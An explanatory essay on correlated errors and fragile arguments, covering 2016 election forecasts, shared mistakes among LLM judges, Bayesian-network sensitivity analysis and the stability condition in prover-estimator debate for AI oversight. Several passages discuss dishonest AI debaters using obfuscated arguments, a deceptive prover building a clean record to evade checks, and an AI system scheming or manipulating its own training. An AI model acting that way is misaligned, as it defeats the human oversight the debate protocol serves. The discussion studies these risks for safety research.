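Zero correlation between every pair of votes does not guarantee that the majority's error rate falls exponentially as votes are added. A hundred such votes, each wrong 10 per cent of the time, could still produce a wrong majority on about one question in 200 if the errors came in rare large groups. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the same warning about research papers, which can depend on one another in groups even when no two are correlated.

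### Shared polling errors in 2016

Forecasters of the 2016 American presidential election used much the same polls. Yet on the day before the vote, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71 per cent chance of winning, the New York Times 85 per cent, HuffPost 98 per cent and the Princeton Election Consortium over 99 per cent, according to the course page *Statistical Models and Uncertainty*.

Donald Trump was behind in several states that he needed to win. Suppose a trailing candidate has a 20 per cent chance in each of three states and must win them all. The candidate's overall chance is 0.8 per cent if the polling errors are independent, but 20 per cent if a single error affects all three states equally.

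The size of the shared error matters just as much. Suppose the favourite leads by two points in the states that will decide the election, and there are so many polls that their separate errors nearly cancel, leaving only the error they share. If that error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the favourite's chance of winning is 99 per cent. With a standard deviation of 2 points it is 84 per cent, and with 3.6 points it is 71 per cent. (These numbers are illustrative, not the forecasters' own settings.) A difference of less than three points in the assumed standard deviation is therefore enough to turn a near-certain win into a fairly open race.

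FiveThirtyEight said after the election that it had used basically the same data as everyone else. Votamatic (2016), another forecasting site, explained that FiveThirtyEight had trusted the polls less, rather than reading them as more favourable to Trump. This widened the range of possible results in both directions and pulled Clinton's chance back towards 50 per cent.

Before the vote, in the Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, Wang defended his confidence partly on the grounds that state polls are accurate. Afterwards he accepted that he had set the correlated error too low. In the Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls (transcript)*, he calls this the major difference between his forecast and the others, and recalls that the correlated error had seemed "a minor parameter" when he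 built the model in July.

We can't tell from one result which forecast was right, but the errors did go in the same direction. The national polls missed by only about two points, while Trump did better than expected in Wisconsin, Michigan, Pennsylvania, North Carolina and several other swing states.

FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model may have treated too much of the uncertainty as independent. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) points out that in the simulations where Trump won California, he won the election only 60 per cent of the time. Any real error large enough to make him win California would surely have affected most other states too. The post conjectures that the modellers had added large independent errors to each state.

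By 2020, the Princeton Election Consortium no longer published a chance of winning. Instead, the consortium published how far the national vote would have to shift to produce a tie, and Joe Biden led by 5.9 points on that measure (Fortune, 2020). Readers still had to judge how likely a shared error that large was, but they could see that the forecast depended on it.

### AI models that fail on the same questions

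Developers often ask several AI models to check an answer, hoping the models will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 items in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. For most of the tests, each model had to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people.

The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Unanimous answers were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent under independence. The majority vote was right on 72.0 per cent of items, and the best single model was right on 71.8 per cent.

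Some of these "errors" are debatable, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree. But even on items where at least 80 per cent of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step slightly raised the correlation between their errors, to 0.46. On a second task, choosing the better of two answers, the correlation was 0.44.

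The pattern is similar in other fields. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but when models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

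*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, so the three are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. Part of the correlation is unavoidable, since two excellent forecasters who both give an event a 70 per cent chance will miss by the same amount whether or not it happens.

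Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

Choosing models from different companies seems to reduce shared mistakes less than one might expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) studied how often two models accept the same false claim, using simple classifiers trained to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation also fell, but shared acceptance rose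 from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent.

The formula for two votes shows why. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims and the correlation is 0.36, both accept 9.8 per cent of them. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 per cent. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 and lowering each model's error rate to 17 per cent reduces it slightly more, to 8.0 per cent. A more independent checker is therefore a poor choice if it is also a few points less accurate.

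Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If two models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. But if both reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the shared error. A model that has learned to avoid contradicting itself can therefore pass the test without being any more accurate.

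### Independent evidence in debate

Prover-estimator debate has relied on von Neumann's idea. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues used repeated voting to make a possibly fragile argument stable, under a definition of stability they have since replaced.

The method requires the question to be s-supported. Roughly, this means each elementary fact in the argument has s separate pieces of evidence, and the human judge will almost certainly be right about each piece, whatever happens with the others. By the paper's Theorem 8.3, if s is large enough, the question has a decomposition in which errors of up to ε in the estimator's probabilities change the probability of the answer by at most ε/2.

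To prove it, they start with a layered argument in which each step uses w results from the layer below. They replace every elementary fact with a majority vote over several pieces of evidence. Before adding each further layer, they make several copies of everything built so far, give each copy fresh evidence and take a majority vote over the results. With enough votes, each majority is wrong with probability at most ε/(2w), so the chance that at least one of the w results a step uses is wrong is at most ε/2.

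Taking majority votes at every layer requires a great deal of evidence. With κ votes in each majority and d layers, every elementary fact needs κ^d independent pieces of evidence, which comes to 1,331 for eleven votes and three layers.

Asking the judge more questions cannot confirm that these pieces are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that independence "cannot be verified via calls to the oracles", where the oracle is their mathematical stand-in for human judgement, and that someone must establish it by other means. A judge can check whether each piece is correct, but two correct pieces may still depend on the same assumption, and both would be wrong if it failed.

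A failure of independence could also make debate unsafe. The proof relies on independence to show both that the argument is stable and that the majority votes agree with the truth. If the pieces of evidence share a mistake, the votes can be nearly unanimous and wrong, and small errors in the estimator's probabilities won't reveal the mistake. UK AISI adds that human judges share biases, so consulting more of them may only repeat the same error.

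*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes a hypothetical set of ten research papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). Suppose each paper's result would be certain if the system were not scheming and would have a one in three chance if it were. Ten independent papers would give a likelihood ratio of 3^10, or about 59,000, against scheming. Now suppose all ten share an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and that if it is false, a scheming system would certainly produce the same results. The ratio drops to about 20, and a thousand more papers built on the same assumption would not raise it above 20.

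UK AISI treats the independence of evidence as a research problem in its own right. It asks how to tell in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent, and whether a condition weaker than s-supportedness would still make debate stable. It also asks which subjects meet such a condition, how to test for it, and whether methods based on Bayes' rule could work with an even weaker one. Another question is whether a second debate could settle disputes about independence, though according to the forum post, the evidence in that debate might share mistakes too.

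The post suggests estimating the correlation from a prover's past debates and rejecting a majority vote if the worst-case limit is too high. This would catch some ordinary shared errors, but a deceptive prover could build a clean record first. Correlations can also change without deception by the prover. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* gives the example of a new system that learns to manipulate its own training. All earlier papers that assumed this was impossible would fail at once, however independent their errors had looked.

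## Can fragility be measured before the question is answered?

Anyone with a rough estimate of each intermediate probability can test a conclusion for fragility. They first write down the decomposition, the rule for combining the answers, and the threshold for the verdict. They then set an error size for each probability, find the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, and simulate errors in all the probabilities at once. Finally, they repeat the test with a different decomposition.

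### Testing an attribution

Suppose a museum wants to know whether a certain artist painted an unattributed picture. About one in five such pictures is genuine, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. The picture has a plausible signature, with a likelihood ratio of 6, and its pigments match the artist's, with a ratio of 4. Its ownership records have a gap, with a ratio of 0.5. The final odds are 1/4 × 6 × 4 × 0.5 = 3, or a probability of 0.75. The museum credits the artist because its rule is to do so when the odds are better than even.

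Error sizes should come from calibration records, which compare people's past probabilities with what happened. Suppose the museum's specialist once gave 80 per cent to each of 200 claims, and 148 of them, or 74 per cent, were true. The specialist was too confident by 0.34 in log-odds, and the museum should correct for this before going further. But calibration is an average over many claims, so it doesn't measure how much individual estimates vary. To measure that, the museum could ask two equally skilled specialists to estimate the same ratios separately. If the differences between the logarithms of their estimates have a standard deviation of 0.42, the standard deviation of each specialist's own errors is about 0.42/√2, or 0.3. An estimate would then be within a factor of 1.35 of the right value about two thirds of the time, though this comparison can't detect errors that the specialists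 share.

The verdict reverses only if correcting the inputs cuts the odds by a factor of three, or 1.10 in log-odds. One input could account for all of this, for example if the signature's ratio should have been 2. If all four inputs are too high, each needs to be off by a factor of only 1.32, the fourth root of three. The correct prior odds would then be 1 to 5.3, and the correct ratios 4.6, 3.0 and 0.38. Each of these errors is about 1.2 decibans, close to the smallest difference that Good thought people could perceive.

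A simulation can estimate how likely such a combination is by drawing a random error for each input, recalculating the odds, and counting the reversals over thousands of runs. A formula is enough here because the errors add up on the log-odds scale. If four independent errors each have a standard deviation of 0.3, their total has a standard deviation of 0.6 and reverses the verdict about 3 per cent of the time. If the errors are fully correlated, the total has a standard deviation of 1.2 and reverses the verdict 18 per cent of the time.

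| Standard deviation of each error | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Fully correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.3% | 4% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 12% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 24% | 29% |
| 1.0 | 29% | 36% | 39% |

These figures assume that errors follow a bell curve, which leaves out occasional blunders. If each input also has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong by a factor of ten, in a random direction, the 3 per cent rises to about 12 per cent, as it does with a correlation of 0.5.

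A reversal means that the right inputs would have led the museum to the other verdict. This is separate from whether the picture is genuine. At odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, there is a 25 per cent chance that someone else painted it, even if every input is exactly right.

For the second decomposition, the museum considers that a pupil in the artist's workshop would have used the same paints and might have signed the master's name. It therefore asks the specialist for a single ratio for the signature and pigments together. The specialist says 9, whereas the separate ratios of 6 and 4 multiply to 24. The odds drop to 1/4 × 9 × 0.5 = 1.1, and independent errors of 0.3 in the three inputs now reverse the verdict 41 per cent of the time. No simulation of the first decomposition could have revealed this, because each one multiplied the two ratios as if the signature and pigments were independent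 evidence, ignoring that a pupil could account for both. The gap between 24 and 9 is 0.98 in logarithms, more than three times the typical error the museum had assumed for an input.

### One input at a time

Changing one input at a time would make the museum's verdict look much safer than it is. In the first decomposition, any one input would have to be wrong by a factor of three to reverse the verdict. With a standard deviation of 0.3, the chance of this is about 1 in 8,000 for each input, or 1 in 2,000 for at least one of the four. When all four have errors at once, the true chance of a reversal is about seventy times as high.

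Chan and Darwiche give an example with a network that predicts pregnancy from several tests. After a positive blood test and a negative urine test, the probability of pregnancy is 0.90, and the user wants it to be at least 0.95. If only the blood test's false-positive rate can change, it must fall from 10 to 5 per cent. If the test's false-negative rate can change too, the false-positive rate only has to fall to 5.8 per cent, with the false-negative rate falling from 30 to 19.1 per cent. The largest change needed in either rate drops from 0.75 to 0.60 in log-odds. Finding this pair takes hardly any extra computing because both rates belong to the same table.

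Reliability engineers use a measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969, the slope of a system's reliability with respect to the reliability of one component. Rausand's *Component Importance* explains that this slope equals the probability that the component is critical, meaning that the system works if the component works and fails if it fails. The same measure applies to subclaims. In the ten-step argument with each step at 0.95, a step is critical if the other nine are true, which has a probability of 0.63. In the majority of eleven, a subclaim is critical only if the other ten split evenly, and the probability of that is about 0.00006.

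Birnbaum's measure for a component depends on the other components and doesn't account for how well anyone knows that component's own reliability. Take an argument that needs two steps, one at 0.99 and one at 0.60. The slope is 0.60 for the first step and 0.99 for the second, so the second ranks higher by Birnbaum's measure. But if the 0.60 comes from ten thousand cases and the 0.99 is a guess, the analyst should check the first step.

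The choice of measure can change which argument ranks as more fragile. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which the chance of failure rises if one component is certain to fail. It is 2.5 for a step in the ten-step argument and about 11 for a subclaim in the majority of eleven. The second figure is larger because the majority's chance of failure was small to begin with.

Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition does not work for components that can fail from a common cause. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), a letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, adds that a group of components may matter even when no single member seems to. It also warns that leaving fires or human performance out of the risk model distorts every measure, and that operators choose different cut-offs for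 "important" without knowing how their choice affects the risk of an accident.

### Dividing up the variance

Variance-based measures let all the inputs vary at once and then divide up the resulting spread in the conclusion. If q is the conclusion's probability and p is one input, the input has two indices:

first-order index = Var(E[q given p]) / Var(q)

total index = E[Var(q given all the other inputs)] / Var(q)

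The first-order sensitivity index of an input probability p is the average share of the variance in the result that would disappear if someone learned the right value of p. The total-effect index is the average share that would remain if someone learned every input except p. Any difference between the two indices comes from effects that p has only in combination with other inputs.

Suppose the museum's errors are independent and, on the log-odds scale, have standard deviations of 0.1 for the prior odds, 0.2 for the signature, 0.3 for the pigments and 0.6 for the ownership gap. The four inputs have equal slopes on this scale, so a slope-based test can't rank them. But the ownership gap accounts for 72 per cent of the variance and the prior odds for only 2 per cent. Errors of these sizes reverse the verdict 6 per cent of the time. Halving the error for the ownership gap would reduce this to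 1 per cent, while halving the error for the prior odds would make almost no difference.

Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli compared the indices with slopes in a network built from 30,985 Europeans' answers to a survey about the COVID-19 pandemic. They varied 55 of the network's 588 probabilities and measured the effect on the probability that a respondent expected serious economic consequences for their country. One input had the second-steepest slope but indices of only about 0.0001. Another input's total index was almost 14 times its first-order index, so nearly all its influence came from combinations with other inputs.

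The comparison shows that the two approaches can give very different results, but it is a poor guide to which survey figures need more care, because every input had the same standard deviation, about 0.14. For an input of 0.021, this is nearly the largest standard deviation possible, and it implies that the right value is almost always close to 0 and occasionally close to 1. Even if that input came from just one person out of 47 giving a particular answer, its sampling error would be only about 0.02.

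Variance-based indices also ignore thresholds. An input may cause most of the variance in a conclusion's probability without ever moving it across the threshold. The expected value of perfect information avoids this problem by counting only errors that change the decision. The standard indices also require independent errors. *Global Sensitivity Analysis in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2021) allows correlated inputs, but it measures the influence of possible observations rather than of errors in a network's probability tables.

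### Ranges instead of single numbers

A credal network is a Bayesian network in which some probabilities are ranges. Mauá and Cozman (2021), in *30 Years of Credal Networks*, show why one might be needed with the example of a 1951 American intelligence report that called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The experts behind the report, when asked for a number, could say only that the probability was between 0.2 and 0.8.

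Calculating with ranges gives the lowest and highest values the conclusion could have. If each of the museum's inputs could be wrong by a factor of 1.32 either way, the final odds lie between 1 and 9, and the probability between 0.50 and 0.90. The verdict only just holds across this range, however the errors are correlated.

The difficulty is that the ranges widen quickly. *Sensitivity analysis* (Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema, 2000) uses a fictitious patient whose cancer may spread and who may develop a brain tumour. The paper's best estimates give a tumour probability of 0.08. The table shows how this probability changes when one input moves across its plausible range.

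| Input | Estimate | Plausible range | Probability of a brain tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cancer spreads | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Tumour if the cancer spreads | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 0.05 to 0.14 |
| Tumour if it does not | 0.05 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.24 |

If all three inputs can take any value in their ranges, the probability of a tumour could be anything from 0.005 to 0.34. Tolo, Patelli and Beer (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for bayesian networks with interval probabilities*, warn that ranges this wide may not help someone make a decision. The extremes occur only if every input is at an extreme of its own range at the same time, and the range doesn't show how unlikely that is.

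Coupé and colleagues recommend using the analysis to decide where experts should spend their time. They start with rough estimates, find the most influential ones, refine those and run the analysis again. Here they would refine the third input first. They stop when the network performs well enough, when better estimates aren't worth the extra effort, or when the experts don't know enough to improve them.

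### The cost of an exact answer

A spreadsheet can handle the museum's problem, but exact analysis of a large network may be infeasible. Kwisthout and van der Gaag (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Sensitivity Analysis and Parameter Tuning*, studied the problem of deciding whether any combination of values for a chosen set of inputs would bring a conclusion up to a given threshold. They proved that this problem is complete for the class NP^PP, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. Solutions to problems in the more familiar class NP are easy to check, but checking a proposed combination here requires calculating a probability in the network, which is itself hard in general.

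The problem is NP-complete even in a polytree, a network with at most one path between any two events. It also remains hard if the inputs come from only a few small tables, because calculating the conclusion is itself hard. Kwisthout and van der Gaag conclude that exact analysis is practical only if probabilities in the network are easy to calculate and few inputs vary. These results are for the worst case, and many real networks will be easier.

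Credal networks have similar problems. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) describes a small network with about 69 billion combinations of extreme values to consider. *On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (2013) proves that the calculation is NP-hard even in trees whose variables have no more than three values. But *Propositional and Relational Bayesian Networks Associated with Imprecise and Qualitative Probabilistic Assesments* (2012) reports that fast methods exist for polytrees whose variables are all yes-or-no. Accepting a looser answer also saves time. The method in *Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (2025) passes ranges along a chain of events and widens them slightly where necessary.

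Recent methods can change several inputs in different tables. Salmani and Katoen (2023), in *Finding an ε-Close Minimal Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, divide the possible values into blocks, discard any block in which no combination reaches the target, and split the blocks they can't yet decide. In one example, a person has tested positive for COVID-19 on both an antigen test and a PCR test, and has a 1.1 per cent chance of not being infected. The aim is to reduce this to 0.9 per cent. Even a PCR test that detected every infection would not be enough. Changing only the antigen test would mean raising its detection rate for people with symptoms from 72 to 95 per cent. The search found a joint solution with rates of about 92 per cent for the antigen test and 97.5 for the PCR test. (This is not quite the smallest change, since 90 and 99 per cent would also work and are closer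 to the original rates of 72 and 95.)

The method worked with up to eight inputs in networks of up to about 100 variables. With sixteen inputs it ran out of memory, and some searches with four inputs took more than half an hour when Salmani and Katoen required greater precision.

Simulation avoids this explosion. Ten thousand random draws are enough to estimate a 3 per cent reversal rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, however many inputs vary. The computer must still calculate the conclusion for every draw. Random draws may also miss a rare combination that an exact search would find, which is a serious weakness if someone could be choosing the errors on purpose.

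### What is visible before any estimate

Readers can learn something about an argument's fragility from its structure, before anyone has estimated a probability. They can count how many subclaims would have to be false to overturn the conclusion. Complexity theorists use more refined versions of this count, such as fractional block sensitivity. Readers can also look for separate lines of evidence, although they may miss a connection, as with the museum's signature and pigments, which looked separate until someone thought of the pupil. They can often spot extreme probabilities too, because they may know that a false match or a part failure is very rare without knowing how rare.

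A network's diagram can also show which way an error would push the conclusion. Bolt, De Bock and Renooij proved this for several kinds of input in *Exploiting Bayesian Network Sensitivity Functions for Inference in Credal Networks*. If a piece of evidence depends directly on the hypothesis and on nothing unobserved, raising its probability under the hypothesis can never make the hypothesis less probable, whatever the other numbers are. The analyst can then find the conclusion's lowest value using one end of that input's range and its highest using the other. In the museum's case, the direction is obvious for every input, so two calculations give the lowest and highest values across all combinations of inputs.

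Structure alone can't show how far the conclusion is from the threshold. If the museum credited the artist only at odds above 2 to 1, the same inputs with independent errors of 0.3 would reverse the verdict 25 per cent of the time instead of 3 per cent. If the ownership records had supported the attribution with a ratio of 5, the odds would be 30 to 1, and even fully correlated errors would bring them below 1 to 1 only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Finding the distance requires a provisional answer, though a rough one is often enough.

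One can sometimes estimate how fragile a verdict will be before the evidence is complete. Suppose the museum has not yet tested the pigments, which would match in 80 per cent of genuine pictures and 20 per cent of others. The odds that the picture is genuine are now 1/4 × 6 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the verdict is no, and independent errors of 0.3 would reverse it 29 per cent of the time. A match would raise the odds to 3 and reduce the chance of reversal to 3 per cent. A mismatch would lower the odds to 0.19, with a 0.3 per cent chance of reversal. If its first decomposition is sound, the museum can therefore tell that the test will make its verdict much more robust, without knowing what the verdict will be.

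### The question or the decomposition?

The museum's two decompositions of the same question had reversal rates of 3 and 41 per cent, so it is fair to object that the test measures the decomposition more than the question. The result can also depend on how finely someone divides the question. If the specialist judged the odds to be 3 to 1 directly, with no subclaims, a single error of 0.3 would reverse the verdict only about once in 8,000 times. That rate is misleadingly low, because a direct judgement of the whole question is likely to have a larger error than a judgement of one ratio. The error size must come from the record for that kind of judgement.

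A fragile decomposition shows only that one route to the answer is fragile. One step in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem was false, but mathematicians found other routes to the theorem. A single robust decomposition would be enough to settle a question if it left out nothing important. The museum's first decomposition was more robust than its second, but it ignored the pupil. Choosing the most robust of several decompositions tends to favour those that leave out awkward possibilities. The museum should instead rely on the decomposition that best describes the situation, and treat a large disagreement between two plausible ones as a sign of fragility.

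Trying every decomposition is impossible. *Simulations in Statistical Workflows* (2025) compares the choices in an analysis to a garden of forking paths, and six choices with three options each give 729 versions. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) reports that formal studies of how conclusions depend on the model are rare, and that analysts often just try the alternatives that come to mind. Different models may not have the same inputs, so comparing their predictions is often easier.

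The estimates behind the test may be wrong, but this matters less when the conclusion is far from the threshold. The log-odds bound limits the error in that distance to the sum of the input errors, so a measured distance of 3 that could be wrong by 1 is still at least 2. Near the threshold, an error of 1 could mean that the conclusion is already wrong.

The reversal rate is less reliable, because it depends on guesses about the size and correlation of the errors. If the museum's errors had a standard deviation of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the rate for independent errors would be 8 per cent instead of 3. A safer claim is that the rate is below 10 per cent. That holds for standard deviations up to 0.43 if the errors are independent, but only up to 0.21 if they are fully correlated. Since correlation is hard to measure, the museum should report both limits.

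### The missing study

No published study seems to have taken a sample of real questions, divided each into subclaims and measured how often realistic errors would reverse the answer. The closest is probably Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli's comparison of eight networks, which found the largest disagreement between slopes and total indices, 0.45, in the liver network Hepar II. But they chose the conclusions at random, used no decision thresholds and gave all the errors the same spread. The 399 trials that Walsh and colleagues examined are a better sample, but the fragility index counts patients and does not measure the effect of errors in subclaims. Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues had different analysts reanalyze 100 studies, but did not vary the probabilities.

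A suitable study would begin with questions that people needed to answer, such as those put to forecasters or doctors, and would fix the threshold for each verdict in advance. At least two teams would break each question into subclaims without seeing each other's work. Several people, working separately, would then estimate the probability of each subclaim without knowing the provisional answer. Some subclaims would need answers that later become known, so that researchers could measure the errors and their correlations instead of guessing them. Language models could supply estimates cheaply, but if they share mistakes, their agreement would make the errors look smaller than they are.

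Estimating the share of fragile questions to within five percentage points would take about 400 questions. If each question is decomposed in two ways, with ten subclaims each and five estimates per subclaim, that makes 40,000 estimates. A margin of ten points would cut this to about 10,000.

Researchers could use the same data to test whether fragility depends on the question. Suppose 30 per cent of all decompositions are fragile. If fragility did not depend on the question, two decompositions of the same question would agree on whether it is fragile 58 per cent of the time, since 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Much higher agreement would suggest that some questions are fragile however people divide them, unless the teams had been trained to divide questions in the same way. The researchers could also ask readers to predict, from the structure alone, which questions will be fragile, and see how often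 they are right.

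## The stability condition in prover-estimator debate

Prover-estimator debate defines the fragility of an argument exactly, and this fragility determines how much reward an honest debater can get. Nobody has measured how many real questions are fragile.

Developers train AI systems partly by having people judge their answers, which stops working once the answers are too complicated for people to judge. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue about an answer in front of a human judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI that has written a large change to a company's software. A second AI objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first AI traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a step that relies on an outside library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that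 the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to check which version is installed.

This works only if the critic can find the flaw. The original debate theorem assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power, so an honest critic could always find it.

### A number nobody can factor

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), nobody had publicly factored it by 1 December 2026. The record is the 270-digit RSA-896, which Weis reports factoring with Claude in September (*RSA-896*, 2026). But a laptop can quickly show that RSA-2048 is composite, meaning it has smaller factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n always leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 15, 2^14 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 4. This proves that 15 is not prime without finding its factors, 3 and 5.

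Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), illustrate the obfuscated arguments problem with RSA-2048, a product of two large primes. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Both debaters know at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater can only pick a range at random, and the dishonest one then divides that range into ten more. The smaller prime has about 309 digits, so the honest debater would have to guess correctly about 308 times in a row.

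The judge can't simply side with whoever says there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic can say the same about a long, correct argument. Checking individual steps often won't settle the question, because almost every step in a flawed argument is right too.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example itself would fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain why factoring is so hard. They take the problem seriously because it arose when people debated physics questions in their experiments. In their recipe for such arguments, the dishonest debater looks for a subclaim that would support its answer, and that is probably true if the answer is right but has about a 50 per cent chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then defends that subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, it either is defending something true or has collected enough false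 assumptions to support almost anything.

The honest arguments were hard to tell apart from these because they were also long. Two of them had about 30 subclaims each when less than half of the argument had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of the final claims for the honest side to win. If an argument needs 60 independent steps, each with a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of only 0.55.

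### How the debate works

In prover-estimator debate, the prover chooses which subclaim to attack, as the critic did in earlier forms of debate. The estimator only gives probabilities. Before the debate, the organisers fix its depth d, which is the number of times the prover will divide a claim, and a number ρ (rho), which limits how fragile the argument may be. In the July 2026 version, the debate then goes as follows.

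1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability for each answer, and the prover earns, on average, 1/ρ^(d+1) times the probability given to its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the claim is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim, which may depend on the answers to the ones before it. An agreed rule combines these into a new probability for the claim.
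4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference times a weight. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses that amount. A prover that said "about right" gains and loses nothing.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The weight is 1/ρ^d in the first round and grows by a factor of ρ each time.
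6. After d rounds, the human judge decides whether the last subclaim is true. The prover gains or loses the difference between that verdict and the estimator's probability, at full weight.

The estimator's score is the prover's with the sign reversed, so it wants its probabilities to be ones that the prover can't profitably correct.

In the factoring example, the estimator no longer has to find the false range. It gives the claim that RSA-2048 is prime a probability of 0. When the prover divides the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator assigns probabilities as if exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be that one. Each subclaim then has a probability of 0.90, and the claim that all ten are true still has a probability of 0, so there is no inconsistency to exploit.

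The prover could still try to gain by calling one of the 0.90 figures too low. If the judge could settle that subclaim directly, the prover would gain 0.10 nine times in ten and lose 0.90 one time in ten, for an average of zero. Calling the figure too high also averages zero. To do better, the prover would need to know something about where the factors are.

### How much errors can grow

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim. If a true conclusion needs ten true subclaims, the estimator can say that exactly one of them is false, without saying which. Its probabilities are then off by only 0.10 for each subclaim but by 1 for the conclusion.

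The stability condition limits this kind of growth. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever the estimator's probability for each subclaim is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the conclusion is within ρε of the truth. This must hold for every combination of such errors.

For an argument that counts votes, ρ is easy to calculate. Let m be the number of true subclaims that support the conclusion, and s the number of them that would have to be false to overturn it. If the estimator calls each one false with probability at most ε, it calls at most mε of them false on average, so it calls s or more false at most mε/s of the time. It can reach that rate by calling a random group of s false mε/s of the time and none false otherwise, so ρ = m/s.

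| Argument | Supporting subclaims | Number that must be false | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of ten true subclaims is enough | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Majority of eleven, all true | 11 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Majority of 900 studies, 600 in favour | 600 | 150 | 4 |
| All ten subclaims needed | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Majority of 99 papers, 50 in favour | 50 | 1 | 50 |

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples behind the third and last rows, in which a claim counts as true if most papers in a large published literature support it. The third row applies this to the earlier question of whether a drug works. The argument in the last row is more than twelve times as fragile by this measure, because a single bad paper would reverse it. In general, an argument that needs all q of its subclaims has a ρ of q, and an argument with q true subclaims, any one of which is enough, has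 a ρ of 1.

The condition assumes the worst-case correlation between errors. For the majority of eleven, with each subclaim at 0.90, this is the case described earlier, where false subclaims come in groups of six. The conclusion's probability is then 1 − 1.83 × 0.10, or about 0.82.

Adding a necessary opening step, such as defining "effective" before counting the 900 studies, raises ρ from 4 to 5. One such step does little harm by this measure, but fifty would raise ρ to 54.

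Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ-stability is equivalent to a limit on fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A block is a set of subclaims whose answers, if all changed at once, would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that can be assigned to the blocks when those containing any one subclaim have a total weight of at most 1. If all ten subclaims are needed, each is a block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the sensitivity is 10.

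Fractional block sensitivity is linked to stability because a dishonest estimator also spreads weight over blocks. It chooses how often to pretend that each block is wrong, but it may not call any subclaim wrong more than ε of the time. It can therefore shift the conclusion by at most ε times the fractional block sensitivity.

### What an honest prover can count on

The first half of the theorem, completeness, concerns a prover that answers truthfully. If the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it will use and each step of its argument is ρ-stable, it can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, even one with unlimited computing power. If each of these two conditions holds on at least 99 per cent of questions, the guarantee holds on at least 98 per cent.

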